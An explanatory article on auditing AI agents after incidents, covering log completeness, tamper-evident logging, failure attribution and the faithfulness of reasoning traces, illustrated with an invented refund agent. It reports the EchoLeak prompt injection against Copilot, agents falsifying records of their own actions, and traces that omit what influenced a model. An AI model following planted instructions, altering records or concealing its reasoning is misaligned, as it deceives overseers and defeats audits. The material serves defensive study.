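Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix with a similar prompt, and this time the record listed the files. As Microsoft said, customers didn't have to install anything, but they had a reason to know about the fix because it doesn't show which earlier records were wrong. For interactions before 18 August 2025, a missing file name is poor evidence that Copilot didn't read the file. An investigator could look for the conversation in the separate compliance records that Microsoft stores in users' mailboxes, and try to identify the file from the summary.

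### Five conditions for an audit

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues distinguish an action that a log covers from one that an auditor can reconstruct. An action is covered if the log holds at least one field about it. To reconstruct the action, the auditor needs enough fields to establish what it did. They measure the two separately:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{relevant actions with any recorded field}}{\text{all relevant actions}}$$

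$$\text{fidelity}=\text{average over covered actions of }\frac{\text{needed fields recorded}}{\text{fields needed}}$$

If a log has an entry for every refund, but each entry has only three of the six fields needed to reconstruct the refund, the log's coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 50%. The Copilot fault, as Office 365 for IT Pros describes it, was a failure of fidelity.

The ability to reconstruct actions is one of five conditions that the framework sets for a defensible audit:

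- **Action recoverability:** the record shows what the agent did.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** it shows the context, including retries, approvals and hand-offs.
- **Policy checkability:** it holds enough to decide whether the action complied with a rule.
- **Responsibility attribution:** it links the action back through other agents and programs to whoever started it.
- **Evidence integrity:** it has protection against undetected changes.

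Each condition can fail while the others appear to hold. A lifecycle coverage percentage alone doesn't show how many steps are missing. There might be one or a thousand missing from a record that includes 90% of a run's phases.

The framework's central proposition concerns policy checkability. Let $F_\pi$ be the fields that a rule $\pi$ requires, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the record. If any field in $F_\pi$ is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, then

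$$\pi(\mathcal{L})=\bot$$

where $\bot$ is the third possible answer, that the record is insufficient to decide. The proof is short. The paper defines a rule as decidable only if the record supplies all the required fields, and here it doesn't. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a deep result, but it means that omitting one field from a log's design can make a whole class of rules uncheckable.

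Suppose the invented retailer's log had no approver field. Its guardrail entries could not show whether a refund above €200 had followed the approval rule. Even the reason "approval received" would not be enough, because the rule requires a named approver. A €150 refund could still be checked, because the amount alone shows that it needed no approval. The proposition is too strict for cases like this, because not every required field is needed every time. It also applies only to the record under examination. If a separate approval server kept the names, adding its log could make the rule decidable again.

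Nian and colleagues have not yet tested the framework with a complete audit of any one deployed system, and their supporting evidence comes from their own tools. They also give no empirical basis for choosing minimum scores, so whether 90% coverage is adequate is a judgment about the particular deployment.

### Reconciling the log with the ledger

To measure coverage, an investigator needs a list of actions that doesn't come from the guardrail. The invented retailer's payment processor lists 160 refunds for the night, while the guardrail log has 150 allowed refunds.

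| | In the processor's list | Not in the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Allow" entry in the log | 144 | 6 | 150 |
| No "allow" entry | 16 | unknown | |
| Total | 160 | | |

If the two records share no call identifier, the investigator has to match payments to log entries one to one, using order number, amount and corrected time. Otherwise a single "allow" could seem to account for both payments in a duplicate. The search should also extend a little beyond both ends of the night, so that it captures both records of a refund allowed just before midnight and paid just after.

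On these figures, 16 of 160 payments, or 10%, have no matching log entry. Some may have nothing to do with the agent. If staff issued seven of them directly through the processor's website, the log is missing 9 of the agent's 153 refunds, or about 6%. The credential used for each payment would help show who issued it. This matters most for the two wrong refunds among the 16, because the retailer shouldn't blame the agent for a refund that an employee issued.

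The timing of the remaining gaps can suggest a cause. A cluster within a few minutes would fit a crash or a period with logging switched off. Gaps spread through the night would fit requests bypassing the guardrail, or several programs writing to one file. Deliberate removal could produce either pattern, so timing alone can't rule it out.

The records are weak evidence that the missing entries and the wrong refunds have a common cause. Two of the 16 unmatched payments were wrong (12.5%), compared with 4 of the 144 matched ones (2.8%). If the six wrong refunds had fallen at random among the 160 payments, two or more would have been in the unmatched group about 11% of the time. The difference in rates still justifies a closer look at the 16 unmatched payments.

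The six allowed refunds that the processor never paid also need an explanation. The processor may have rejected them, or the connector may have failed before sending them. If their log entries record that the payment service accepted the request, one of the two records is wrong or the payment is still pending. The investigator should also compare the orders in the two unmatched groups. If refunds were matched by call identifier, a failed first attempt followed by an unlogged retry would leave the same order in both groups.

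The processor's list doesn't include other kinds of actions. Investigators need to check the agent's e-mails against the mail server and its order lookups against the database's own access log, if there is one. An action that left no record anywhere belongs in the cell marked "unknown".

### How much a clean sample proves

Checking every record is practical for 160 refunds but not for several million. An investigator can instead draw a random sample of $n$ records from the outside list and look for each in the log. If the log contains all of them, the investigator can be 95% confident that the share of listed records missing from the log is below about $3/n$.

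The rule follows from a short calculation. If a share $m$ of the actions is missing from the log, the chance that a random sample contains none of them is

$$(1-m)^n$$

Setting this to 5% gives

$$m = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If every sampled record appears in the log, the upper bound on the missing share is about 3% for a sample of 100 and 1% for a sample of 300. The bound rises to about $4.7/n$ if one sampled record is missing from the log and about $6.3/n$ if two are. The investigator doesn't need this rule for the retailer's night, because they checked all 160 payments and found 16 without an entry.

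The rule fails if the sample isn't random. Checking three hundred refunds from a quiet afternoon reveals little about a night when the server crashed. When losses come in bursts, neighboring records also provide less information than the same number of independent records would. Software changes cause a similar problem. In the Copilot Studio case, a clean test in October would have given false reassurance about November.

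The outside list must also be independent of the log. If the retailer's finance team built its refund report from guardrail entries, every line would match even if the log had gaps.

A random sample can correctly show that few log entries are missing and still miss the ones in dispute. Suppose the only entries missing from the night's log were those for two wrong refunds. A random sample of 50 of the 160 payments would include neither refund about 47% of the time. The investigator would then correctly conclude that less than 6% of entries were missing, but would not discover that the refund entries were among them. Payments already in dispute therefore need individual checks in addition to the sample.

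### What survives when the logs don't

When the guardrail log is gone, an investigator can still reconstruct part of what happened from ledgers, mailboxes and transcripts. But as Nian and colleagues state in *Auditable Agents*, no later analysis can recover a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere. For example, if the approval tool never stored who clicked "approve", an expert can't work out the name from the payment.

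Text can carry some evidence of its origin if the developers prepare for this in advance. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, test a method called implicit execution tracing for systems in which several agents contribute to one text. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the model's choice of tokens, the words and word fragments from which it builds text. An auditor who holds the keys can later score how well each token $j$ fits each agent $a$, and average the scores over a window of $w$ tokens:

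$$f(t,a)=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1}x_j(a)$$

The agent with the highest average score probably wrote that stretch. A lasting change in the scores suggests that another agent took over.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Existing watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, assigned about 74% to 84% correctly. Two language models that had to work out who wrote what from the unmarked text alone stayed below 33%. The marking did not significantly affect the model's accuracy on two sets of arithmetic and math problems.

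Finding the agent responsible for a failure proved much harder. After the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks, three analysis methods identified the responsible agent in at most 4.17% of cases. With the tracing signal, they succeeded in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, so they still named the wrong agent, or none, about three times in four. When the transcripts had both the names and the tracing signal, the methods succeeded in only 33% to 54% of cases. An investigator could use such a result as a lead but shouldn't base a finding of responsibility on it.

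The method also depends on cooperation before the incident, because every agent must apply its key as it writes and the auditor must have the register of keys. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal, and the researchers didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove or forge it. A refund call contains little more than an order number and an amount, so it is probably too short to carry a usable signal. A long e-mail promising a refund might be enough to identify the agent that wrote it, but the investigator would still need the ledger to find out whether the retailer paid.

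## Checking whether the log was altered

Someone may have edited a guardrail log even if it matches the payment ledger line by line, because the ledger lists amounts and order numbers but not who approved a refund or which policy version applied. To rely on the log for those details, an investigator needs evidence that nobody has changed them since the guardrail recorded them. Most of that evidence exists only if the company arranged for it before the incident.

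### Who could change the record

An outside attacker who broke into the retailer's systems may want to delete the entries that show how they got in. An insider may want to change a single field. In the invented case, suppose J. Moreau never approved the €240 refund, and the employee who had switched off the approval rule typed in Moreau's name the next morning. The company has a strong motive to alter the log once a customer or regulator brings a claim. It usually also has the most access, because its staff control the guardrail, the storage and any keys that protect the log. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents have also falsified records of their own actions, though the investigators did not see an agent successfully edit the original transcripts.

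Where a log is stored determines who can reach it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular agents that run on users' own machines. In all four, the code that restricts access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text. A malicious message that subverts the text-handling code may therefore also get past the file restrictions and give an attacker access to a log on the same machine. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the guardrail and its log on a separate host for which the agent has no credentials. If the company has set this up correctly, the agent is unlikely to have altered the log, but the host's administrators could have.

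### Append-only storage and hash chains

Append-only storage accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones, which stops an agent or a careless employee from overwriting the log. But if the block is only a setting, an administrator can turn it off, edit the log and turn it on again. On the integrity scale that Nian and colleagues propose, append-only storage is one step above no protection, because nothing in the entries ties them to one another. It also protects only the stored original, so an investigator who receives an exported copy can't tell from the copy whether it matches.

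A hash chain builds the check into the log by storing in each entry a fingerprint of the one before it, which is a number calculated from that earlier entry's contents. Real fingerprints are far too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the refund amount, and keeps the last two digits. If the first entry's fingerprint is 40 and the second entry records a refund of 35, the second entry's fingerprint is 7 × 40 + 35 = 315, which shortens to 15.

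| Entry | Refund | Previous fingerprint, stored in the entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €240 | 00 | 40 |
| 2 | €35 | 40 | 15 |
| 3 | €80 | 15 | 85 |
| 4 | €60 | 85 | 55 |

Suppose someone changes the second refund from €35 to €99. That entry's fingerprint becomes 79, but entry 3 still holds 15, so the change shows. To hide it, the editor has to put 79 into entry 3, which changes that entry's fingerprint to 33, and then put 33 into entry 4, whose fingerprint becomes 91. Every link then matches again. The only remaining difference is that the last fingerprint is now 91 instead of 55, and no entry in the log holds the last fingerprint.

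Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. If someone deletes entry 4, the links between the first three entries still match, and the result looks like a complete log of three refunds. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which describes a screening system for genome-editing plans that keeps this kind of log, notes that every beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain. A change to the last entry goes unnoticed for the same reason. To detect either one, the investigator needs another source for the final fingerprint or, for a deletion, the number of entries.

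Real systems mostly use a function called SHA-256, which produces 32-byte fingerprints. Under the toy rule, about one random change in a hundred would leave the fingerprint the same, but nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

A disk fault can break a link without any tampering, and so can an export that writes the same fields in a different order, because the fingerprint depends on the exact bytes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a prototype log for agents' actions, avoids the export problem by using a format that allows only one way to write each entry. For other logs, the investigator should obtain the original file before concluding that anyone edited it.

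### Signatures and changing keys

Anyone who knows the method can recalculate a plain hash chain after altering the log. One remedy is to mix a secret key into each fingerprint, so that only a key holder can produce a valid one. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a chain on logs of ten entries. The tests covered five kinds of tampering, including editing a field, removing a middle entry and forging a fingerprint, with 100 trials of each, and the check detected all 500. This confirms that the software worked as designed but provides little evidence of how it would perform against real attacks, because the tests assumed an attacker without the key and did not include cutting off the end of the log.

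With a shared secret key, anyone who can check the log can also forge it. If the retailer gave its key to the investigator, either could later accuse the other of changing an entry. Digital signatures avoid this by using a pair of keys. The retailer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't produce new signatures. The guardrail Aegis signs and chains its records, which puts it at the top of the scale in *Auditable Agents*.

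A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key approved those exact bytes. If the retailer holds that key, it can sign a false entry. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that seals records of whole agent runs. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that no later check would detect a false record signed by the key's custodian. An investigator should also ask where the key is stored. BioFirewall's public release keeps its default signing key for approved plans in the same process as the screening software. Ali and colleagues say that a real deployment needs a separate signing service and a checker who can't sign.

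A thief who steals the key could also rewrite old entries, unless the key changes over time. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a cheap way to protect entries written before an attacker captures the machine. The machine uses a new key for each entry and calculates it from the last one with a function $H$ that nobody can run backwards:

$$K_{i+1} = H(K_i)$$

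The machine then destroys the old key. An attacker who breaks in at 03:00 finds only the current key, from which they can calculate every later key but no earlier one. They can therefore forge new entries but can't alter the 02:14 refund undetected. This property is called forward integrity. The attacker could still delete everything after 02:00, but couldn't write replacements because the machine has destroyed the keys for that period. The log would stop at 02:00, and a checker who knew that the guardrail had run for longer would notice.

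Whoever checks the entries needs the first key and can calculate all the others from it. If the retailer holds that key, the scheme protects against burglars but not against the retailer. A later version uses digital signatures, so people can check the entries without being able to calculate the keys. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a message in which Kelsey says that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

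### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry against the end of a hash chain means working through every later entry. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. The software takes the fingerprints of the entries in pairs and calculates a fingerprint of each pair, then pairs those results, and continues until only one fingerprint, the root, remains. With four entries whose fingerprints are $h_1$ to $h_4$, the root is

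$$R = H\big(H(h_1,h_2),\,H(h_3,h_4)\big)$$

To prove that entry 3 belongs to the tree, the retailer supplies the entry, $h_4$ and $H(h_1,h_2)$. The investigator calculates the root from these and compares it with a root obtained earlier. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof. Since $2^{11} = 2{,}048$, a proof for any of the night's 2,000 entries takes at most 11 fingerprints of 32 bytes, or 352 bytes. The retailer could prove to its customer that the €240 refund is in the log without showing other customers' entries.

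A second kind of proof, the consistency proof, shows that a later version of the log contains the whole of an earlier one, with new entries only at the end. Both kinds of proof are reliable only if the root they are checked against is. If the retailer stores the only copy of the root, it can edit an entry, build a new tree and supply valid proofs for that tree.

### Anchors and witnesses

A company that holds the log, the software and the keys can therefore rebuild the entire log. In the four-entry example, the retailer could change €35 to €99, recalculate the chain so that it ends in 91, and sign the result again. Every link and signature would be valid. But if the retailer had sent the original final number, 55, to its outside auditor that night, the auditor could compare the two numbers and see that the log had changed. A fingerprint sent to an outside party at a known time is called an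 anchor, and it must be kept outside the company's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes anchoring agents' records on a blockchain, warns that outsiders must still trust the operator if an append-only log stays in the operator's own domain.

Anchors protect only the entries written before them. The refund agent's 2,000 calls in eight hours come to about 42 every ten minutes. With an anchor every ten minutes, an average of about 21 entries, and at most about 42, have no outside fingerprint, so someone who controls the system can still rewrite them. More entries would be unprotected in a busy hour, so a company might prefer to anchor after a fixed number of entries.

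An anchor also limits when someone could have invented an entry. Suppose the retailer lodged a fingerprint at 02:20 that covers Moreau's approval at 02:15:40. An employee can't have added the approval the next morning, though someone could have invented it in the four minutes before the anchor.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare what each type of outside party requires people to trust. Using a timestamping service means trusting the service, and using a public log of fingerprints means trusting whoever runs it. In both cases, the two sides of a dispute should have agreed beforehand on which one to use. They don't need to agree beforehand on a public blockchain, but they must trust that it will keep running and that nobody can reverse it. They must also know which account on the chain belongs to the company, or the company could anchor two versions of the log under two names.

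The retailer might show a regulator one version of the log and a customer another, which is called a fork. If both versions had valid links and signatures, neither reader could detect the fork alone. A witness, an outside party that signs successive versions of a log, can prevent forks by demanding a consistency proof before each signature. The web's certificate system is moving toward this arrangement. In the July draft of the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), outside parties check the logs of the organizations that issue website certificates, add their own signatures, and may keep full copies.

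Keeping a copy of the log matters because an anchor contains only a 32-byte fingerprint, and nobody can recover the entries from it. If the retailer loses its log, the fingerprint proves only that some log existed. The retailer can also delay its anchors while it edits recent entries, so the investigator should list the anchor times and ask about any gap around the incident.

### Trusted hardware

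Special hardware can protect the key or the program. A hardware security module holds a private key and signs on request without releasing it, so a thief can't copy the key. But anyone who can send requests to the module can still get a false entry signed. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that can produce a signed statement identifying the program it is running. If the guardrail ran in one, an outsider could check that the retailer hadn't replaced it with a version that skipped or altered entries.

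Bindschaedler and colleagues regard this as a promising way to make the recorder harder to bypass, but they haven't built it. The guarantee fails if someone obtains the key that signs the statements, and information may leak from the sealed area. The statement also covers only the program inside that area. If the approval screen runs on an ordinary server and sends a false "yes", genuine guardrail software will record the "yes" as received.

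### What the protections cost

Agent Flight Recorder records eight kinds of information about each action, including the guardrail's verdict, the human approval and the effects. It links the entries in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree over every 100 entries, and stores each tree's fingerprint on a public blockchain, linked to the previous one. Bindschaedler and colleagues added these layers one at a time and measured the overhead on simulated agent activity. They then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions.

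| Protection | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions caught | Reordering caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed fields | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle tree | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With anchor | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

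The chain caught 90% of the alterations and missed only changes to the last event, the same weakness shown in the four-entry example. The Merkle tree caught these changes because the test compared the log with fingerprints saved before the tampering. An attacker who could also replace the saved fingerprints would have escaped detection, so the tree's 100% depends on where the fingerprints are stored.

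Full protection took about 27 microseconds longer per event than plain logging. Events that closed a batch took much longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the software had to prepare and sign an anchor, but a live system could do that in the background. The cryptography takes little time compared with the wait for durable storage that Beshane measured on different hardware. The fully protected log for the retailer's night would take up about one megabyte.

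At the prices the paper assumes, the fee for one anchor is about $6.89 on the main Ethereum blockchain and about a quarter of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. The retailer's 48 anchors a night would cost about $330 on the main blockchain and 11 cents on the cheaper network.

NovaFabric seals a whole run instead of each event. It packs the records into one file, signs it, obtains a timestamp and adds it to an append-only Merkle log. In tests, its checks rejected all three kinds of tampering tried. The seal can be made only when the run ends, so it doesn't protect the records during a long run. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also had 314 machines in ten regions send files to NovaFabric at once. The system lost no files, but it accepted at most 61.6 requests a second, and the slowest 1% took 26.8 seconds or more. That would be a serious limit for a large operator but wouldn't matter to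 the retailer.

### An unchanged record can still be false

These protections all start when the software writes an entry. They can show that the record hasn't changed since then, but not that the entry was true or that the software recorded everything. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by a coding agent's software, then made the software write false entries. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

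Zhao gives a short proof that checking a log's entries, signatures and anchors can't rule out omissions. Suppose every refund in one night's log has a valid approval, and a second night is identical except for one unapproved refund that the software never logged. The entries, signatures and anchors are the same on both nights, so any check that reads only those must give the same result for both. Such a check can't establish that every refund was approved, because that is false on the second night. An authentic record of one refund is enough to disprove the claim if a complete approval log has no approval for it.

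The same limit applies after a break-in. Keys that change over time, together with anchors, protect the entries the machine wrote before the attacker got in, but the attacker can have false entries sealed from then on. The investigator therefore has to estimate when the break-in happened and rely less on entries written after it.

Comparing a record with a log kept outside the agent's software detects alterations far more reliably than reading the record carefully. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. One AI model caught 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean ones. Another caught 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the clean ones. Panels of three people caught 37%. Comparison with an outside log, using rules fixed in advance, caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered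 records.

Whoever ran the system in that test also owned the outside log and could in principle have rewritten it. So the researchers also retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched byte for byte. The retailer could use such copies to confirm what the model asked for.

### How much protection is enough

The argument for heavy cryptography is that the company keeping the log may be the one under investigation. The company sets its own access rights, and an outsider has little way to verify months later who could edit the log on 12 November. An outsider can check an anchor without trusting the company. Such protection is uncommon. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven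 tools for tracing agents' activity, and none offered cryptographic evidence of tampering with stored records.

Separate storage with strict access rights already stops the agent, most attackers and most employees from altering the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who built a blockchain system, say that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. Cryptographic systems can also have faults of their own. NovaFabric's evaluation found six defects in the system and its test material, and no independent party had yet tried its procedure for outside verification.

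For a company like the retailer, the second view is mostly right. Write-once storage under a separate account guards against the people most likely to alter the log, and sending a 32-byte fingerprint of the log to an outside service every ten minutes would expose changes made by the retailer itself. A public blockchain is worth the trouble mainly when companies share a system but don't trust each other's choice of auditor. More elaborate seals would add little, because the greater risk is that an entry was false or missing from the start, which only a second record can reveal.

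Many companies will have no anchors. Copies of the log that left the company's control for other reasons can partly replace them. A backup held by another firm or a log feed sent to a security supplier can show what the entries contained on a given date. If the retailer e-mailed its accountant a count of the night's refunds at 08:00, an investigator can use it to check whether the log still has the right number of refund entries, but not whether their contents have changed.

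## Working out why the agent acted

A complete and unaltered guardrail log gives only the order of events. Suppose the invented refund agent looks up order 58213 and requests the €240 refund a few seconds later. The lookup may have led to the refund, or the agent may have already decided on the refund after reading a customer's message and looked up the order only to get the amount. *From Agent Traces to Trust* gives a similar example of an agent that retrieves a web page and later sends an e-mail. A flat log of those two steps doesn't show whether the e-mail's recipient and text came from the page, the user's instruction or the model's own reasoning.

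The claim that the message caused the refund means that the agent would not have made the refund without the message. Logs record only runs that happened, so an investigator has to infer what the agent would have done without the message from other records or from experiments.

### System, context and cognition

It helps to have a list of possible causes before testing any of them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) provides such a list, drawing on methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error.

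System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever it runs. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that passes text and tool calls in and out of the model). Contextual factors are specific to the task, and include a vague request, a tool with more access than the job needs, and information that is missing, wrong or planted by an attacker. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent responded to these factors. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. These terms come from psychology, but they only classify visible failures and don't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

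The refund agent made an error of observation if it never opened the return record, and an error of understanding if it opened the record but took "return requested" to mean "goods received". It could also have read the record correctly and put the customer's demand first, or chosen the right refund and entered the wrong order number. These errors are closest to the harm, but system and contextual factors produce them, so an investigator who stops at "the agent misread the record" hasn't yet found anything the retailer can fix.

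System factors can be hard to identify, even for the company that developed the system. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the flattery.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot unrelated to its missing audit entries. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without the recipient doing anything. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories describe what happened but not why Copilot complied. Its scaffolding didn't stop the malicious text from entering or the confidential data from leaving, but the design isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which check failed or whether there was one. Copilot may have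 failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have recognized that they came from elsewhere and followed them anyway. Labeling outside text more clearly might help in the first case but not in the second.

To settle the matter, an investigator would need the e-mail as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the reasoning trace, and the change log for Microsoft's defenses and its patch. A guardrail log contains very little of this. The table compares Ezell and colleagues' list of records with the retailer's invented log.

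| Record | Factors it helps to identify | In the invented guardrail log |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | system | no |
| User's messages | contextual | no |
| Web pages, documents and other outside text | contextual | no |
| Logs of scaffolding components | system | the guardrail's own decisions |
| Reasoning trace | all three | no |
| Model's replies and actions | all three | tool calls, but not replies to customers |
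| Times and identifiers | all three | yes |
| System documentation and change logs | system | policy version only |
| Model version, temperature, random seed | all three, mainly through replay | the agent's version only |
| Details of tools, their state and errors | contextual | tool name and final response |

The biggest gap is in the contextual rows, because a planted message would appear there. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also proposes preserving organizational records, such as design changes after launch, documented safeguards and the route for approvals. If a manager had told the retailer's night staff to clear every approval within two minutes, the agent's logs would not contain that instruction.

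### Finding the step that went wrong

With the full transcript, an investigator can look for the step at which the run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured how well language models do this. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. For each failure, the model has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If $Z(\tau)=1$ means that run $\tau$ failed, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected, the decisive step is

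$$t^*=\min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}$$

The definition depends on a corrected run, but the three experts who labeled the failures worked from the logs and did not rerun the systems. They spent 84 hours on the labels, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of them.

Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. It was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5% correct. Its best score for naming the step was 14.2%, when it went through the log step by step, barely better than the roughly 11.6% expected from random picks. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, every method almost always missed the right step.

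Scores have risen a lot since. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which earlier steps each later step took information from, and then trace each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one Who&When failure, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in the table at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA picked step 16, as the experts had. Across the whole benchmark, it identified the exact step in 52.7% of failures and came within three steps in 71.7%. Newer models account for part of the gain. When Deng and colleagues reran a 2025 method that repeatedly halves the log, it reached 37.5% with one newer model.

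Logs in the Who&When benchmark contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers couldn't reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the benchmark's failures from those outputs alone. The paper's own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full inputs, outputs and system descriptions.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
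|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best scores in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs, DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| TraceElephant, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The TraceElephant rows compare the same failures with different evidence, so they are the most useful to an investigator deciding what to request. Full records nearly doubled the chance of finding the right step. Without them, a model could often still identify the right agent, probably because an agent's role can be seen in its outputs.

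The 80.3% on Who&When Pro needs more caution because the benchmark's developers created the failures by inserting one error into each run, and inserted errors can be unusually easy to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that reads the reasoning at each step in isolation. It found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's systems. In one of those systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped after the inserted error. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. Models without such training lost at most 9 points, so the finding doesn't show that DeFA relied on the same shortcut.

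On another benchmark, a word-counting classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of errors that agents had made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the first kind and 54.5% of the second. Investigators deal with the second kind, so the Who&When and TraceElephant scores are the better guide.

Researchers also disagree about which step to call decisive. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest mistake that mattered. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later checker if it was supposed to catch the mistake and failed. In the €240 refund, the decisive step might be the agent's misreading of the return record under the first rule and J. Moreau's approval under the second. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure from the first visible deviation and the later symptoms. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026),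 some studies consider the search for a single decisive step ill-posed. An incident report should therefore state which rule it used, and investigators should treat a model's choice of step as a place to start reading.

### Reading the reasoning trace

The agent's reasoning trace may include a reason for the refund. To test whether traces include what influenced a model's answer, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a note suggesting one of the answers. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. In 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

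Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged influential hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was 53.9% across all the models for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an investigator who has only the agent's final message has a much poorer record. These rates depend partly on the scoring method. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

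Traces are less reliable for information that arrives through a tool, as a customer's message may when a refund agent retrieves support tickets. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a person's preferences, sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the output of a tool. They counted answers that followed the preference even though the trace recorded no decision to do so. On every model, such answers were more common when the information came from the tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. The questions were about topics such as politics and ethics, so the exact figures may not apply to refunds.

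Asking for better records didn't reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of each piece of information and explain its effect, the gap narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On some of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the traces became worse for information in the user's message. They also asked another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to detect the influence from the transcripts. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For information from a tool, adding the reasoning trace to the rest of the transcript made no detectable difference.

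Traces can still be useful evidence. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace can be incomplete without being false, since it compresses a large computation into a short text. In some settings, giving models more computation when they answered raised the rate at which they mentioned hints to as much as 90%. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that traces stay informative when a model would have to do extra reasoning to hide an influence. By that logic, a fraud that required the agent to split a refund into several calculated amounts would probably leave signs in the trace, but a message containing only "refund this order" might not.

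A trace that doesn't mention the message is thus weak evidence that the message played no part. A mention is better evidence that it did, though the agent might have made the refund anyway. Some traces omit more than one influence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which a trace contains no false statements but leaves out so much of the decision that a reader couldn't have predicted the action from it.

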